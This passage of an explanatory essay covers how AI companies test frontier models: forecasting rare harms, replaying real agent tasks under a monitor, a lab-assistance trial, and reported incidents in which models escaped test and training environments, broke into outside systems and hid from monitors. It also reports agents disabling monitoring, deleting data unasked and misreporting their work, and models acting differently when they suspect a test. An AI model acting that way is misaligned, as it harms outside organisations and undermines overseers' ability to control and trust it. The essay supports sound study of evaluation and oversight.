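| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 32% |

A tester with 1,000 prompts could estimate only the first two rows, and would probably see no harmful answer if the model answered each prompt once. But among a million user prompts, about ten would produce a harmful answer at least a third of the time. Jones and colleagues reported useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

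The method extrapolates, like the straight line through the bugs in Butler and Finelli's program, but over a much shorter distance. It also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. People trying to make the model misbehave will search for the worst prompts, so they will find them sooner than the curve predicts.

OpenAI tests more directly, by replaying real work. For GPT-6 Astra, it took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, Codex, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had the new model write that turn. Another AI model simulated the computer tools' responses. An automatic monitor then graded any misbehaviour and found 34 cases that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting stored data without asking. GPT-5.6 Sol had 73 such cases on the same tasks.

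That is 53% fewer, but the counts are small, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. At the new model's rate, a million such tasks would contain about 630 serious cases. The monitor found no cases at its top level, where the behaviour is part of a wider plan against the user's interests. By the rule of three, the true rate of such cases could still be as high as 55 per million.

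The comparison has two weaknesses. The first is that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being in a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model mentioned it, the reduction was slightly larger, at 57%. The second is harder to correct. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less, so part of the reduction may be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The planted-target test doesn't have this problem, because testers could see from the model's actions whether it attacked.

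### Trials that outlast the release schedule

Some dangers depend on what people can do with a model's help, which takes much longer to measure. In a February 2026 post for METR, a researcher describes a trial he helped run in summer 2025. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties, which raised the fear that AI could guide beginners through dangerous laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet, and gave them eight weeks to perform basic laboratory tasks.

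The AI group showed some signs of an advantage on individual steps, but was not significantly more likely to complete all three core tasks. This surprised most of the experts who had made predictions. The trial may have understated what the AI could do, because 40% of the participants never gave the models a picture, which can help identify what went wrong. The trial was still better evidence about beginners than any quiz.

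The trial was also slow. Four people worked on it for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The post therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from any release, to check whether the quick tests are good predictors. It estimates that this trial cost $1.9 million, about the same as some leading sets of biology questions, and describes the shortage of people who can run one as a bigger obstacle than money.

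This would make the quick tests more trustworthy without delaying every model. But as the author says, it works only if the company can tighten the safeguards after a bad result and a few months at higher risk are tolerable. It would not help with an open-weight model.

### Tests that reach the outside world

Unlike the kettle maker's test samples, a frontier AI model can harm people outside the laboratory while it is being tested or trained. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to be in an isolated test environment got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. In September, another OpenAI model, this one in training, got out of a supposedly closed environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI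 has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

Testing a model puts outsiders at risk without their consent, and the usual calculation of a test's value leaves out that risk. Testing also involves some reliance on the model, because a company that gives a capable agent a task and a computer is already relying on it to stay within its limits.

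Simulation avoids the harm but makes the test easier for the model to recognise. The UK's AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra through simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models generated all the responses, so no real system was involved. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, GPT-6 Astra went after targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet use, that fell to 2 of 500.

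The model often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and the Institute doesn't know how much this affected its actions. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the result is weak evidence of how it would behave in real use. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before overstepping. A model willing to attack anything it believes is simulated could make the same mistake and attack a real system.

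### Safety cases before training continues

After the September breakout, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. According to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, the company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The pause lasted 11 days. Having to write a safety case before resuming would have made the company explain what it was confident about and why.

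OpenAI later published part of such an argument. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company had sent teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its training environments, and that they found weaknesses in almost every service that provided limited internet access. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and cut off internet access during training. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. If this were a claim in a safety case, a critic would ask whether agents could exploit more difficult routes.

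The usual objection, that safety cases turn into advocacy, applies here too. They also need rewriting every few months, because each new model may be able to escape from an environment that held the last one. As long as the evidence for a model's good behaviour is this easy to dispute, a safety case has to rest more on containment than on that behaviour. Containment may be enough to justify training without internet access, but it can't justify a release, because customers want agents that can use the internet.

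### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. The evaluators would see internal results and have more time than the three days Apollo had. They might also get better access than Apollo, which could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought and so had to compare GPT-6 Astra's awareness of tests with that of an older model.

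On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety groups, said they had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems that the company had missed.

An evaluator who depends on a company for access has a reason not to offend it, and one bound by confidentiality can't warn the public. Barez worries that companies could use such arrangements to shape regulation for their own benefit. Evaluators also need the power to delay a release, or at least to publish their disagreement, because managers can overrule people who have the evidence, as Thiokol's managers did with their own engineers.

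### Gradual release as a further test

Joey KL, writing on the forum LessWrong, suggests treating early use by a limited group as a regular part of the safety evidence. It is hard to build a test that a clever model can't tell from real use, whereas real use contains nothing artificial for the model to recognise. Companies already do something close to this. OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-6 Astra an initial period of restricted use by its own staff before making it more widely available inside the company. Joey KL complains that developers don't systematically count what they learn this way.

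As with the kettle pilot, early use has to expose faults while limiting the harm they do. It probably will if the agent misreports its work, because these mistakes are common enough to notice and each does little harm. It is unlikely to do either if the agent very occasionally attacks outside systems, since a small group may never see an attack and a single one could do most of the damage. Early users who know they are testers may also behave differently from ordinary customers, and they may not include anyone trying to misuse the model.

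### The dispute over pace

Amodei has called for the industry to slow down, and both he and Altman have said that safeguards are not ready. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both men's companies, has warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, calls such warnings "doomsday narratives", according to CBS News. The investor David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, thinks that caution is reasonable but that the warnings are turning into a panic. Others fear that restrictions would let China overtake the United States.

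Much of this disagreement is about the size of the loss. If the kettle maker stands to lose 5,000 in a disaster and a delay costs 5, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the loss were only 100, the delay would have to lower the chance by more than 5 points. People who think AI could kill everyone will therefore accept long delays for very small reductions in risk, unlike people who consider this a fantasy.

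Rivals complicate the calculation. Suppose two companies each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and either could halve its own chance by waiting two months. The total chance is about 4% if neither waits, 3% if one waits, and 2% if both wait. A company that waits alone bears the full burden of its delay but removes only a quarter of the danger. If its customers move to a more careless rival, its delay may not reduce the danger at all. This argument supports agreements between companies and between countries more than it supports going faster, but it does weaken the case for asking one company to stop by itself.

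Delay also harms people, as it did with streptokinase, if a better model would have sped up medical research or found security flaws before criminals did. But a company that holds back one version for two months while selling the previous one gives up only a small part of these benefits. The loss would be much larger if the whole industry stopped for years.

Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield University told the Science Media Centre that governments should set enforceable limits, and that slowing down isn't the point. Baronchelli would slow deployment while research continues. That would protect customers, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in or the September breakout, because those happened in OpenAI's own tests and training.

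Some delay is avoidable. The METR post points out that safeguards can take months to build, so companies should have them working before a trial shows they are needed. A company that does this can respond to a bad result by switching on the safeguards, and has less reason to hope the result is wrong.
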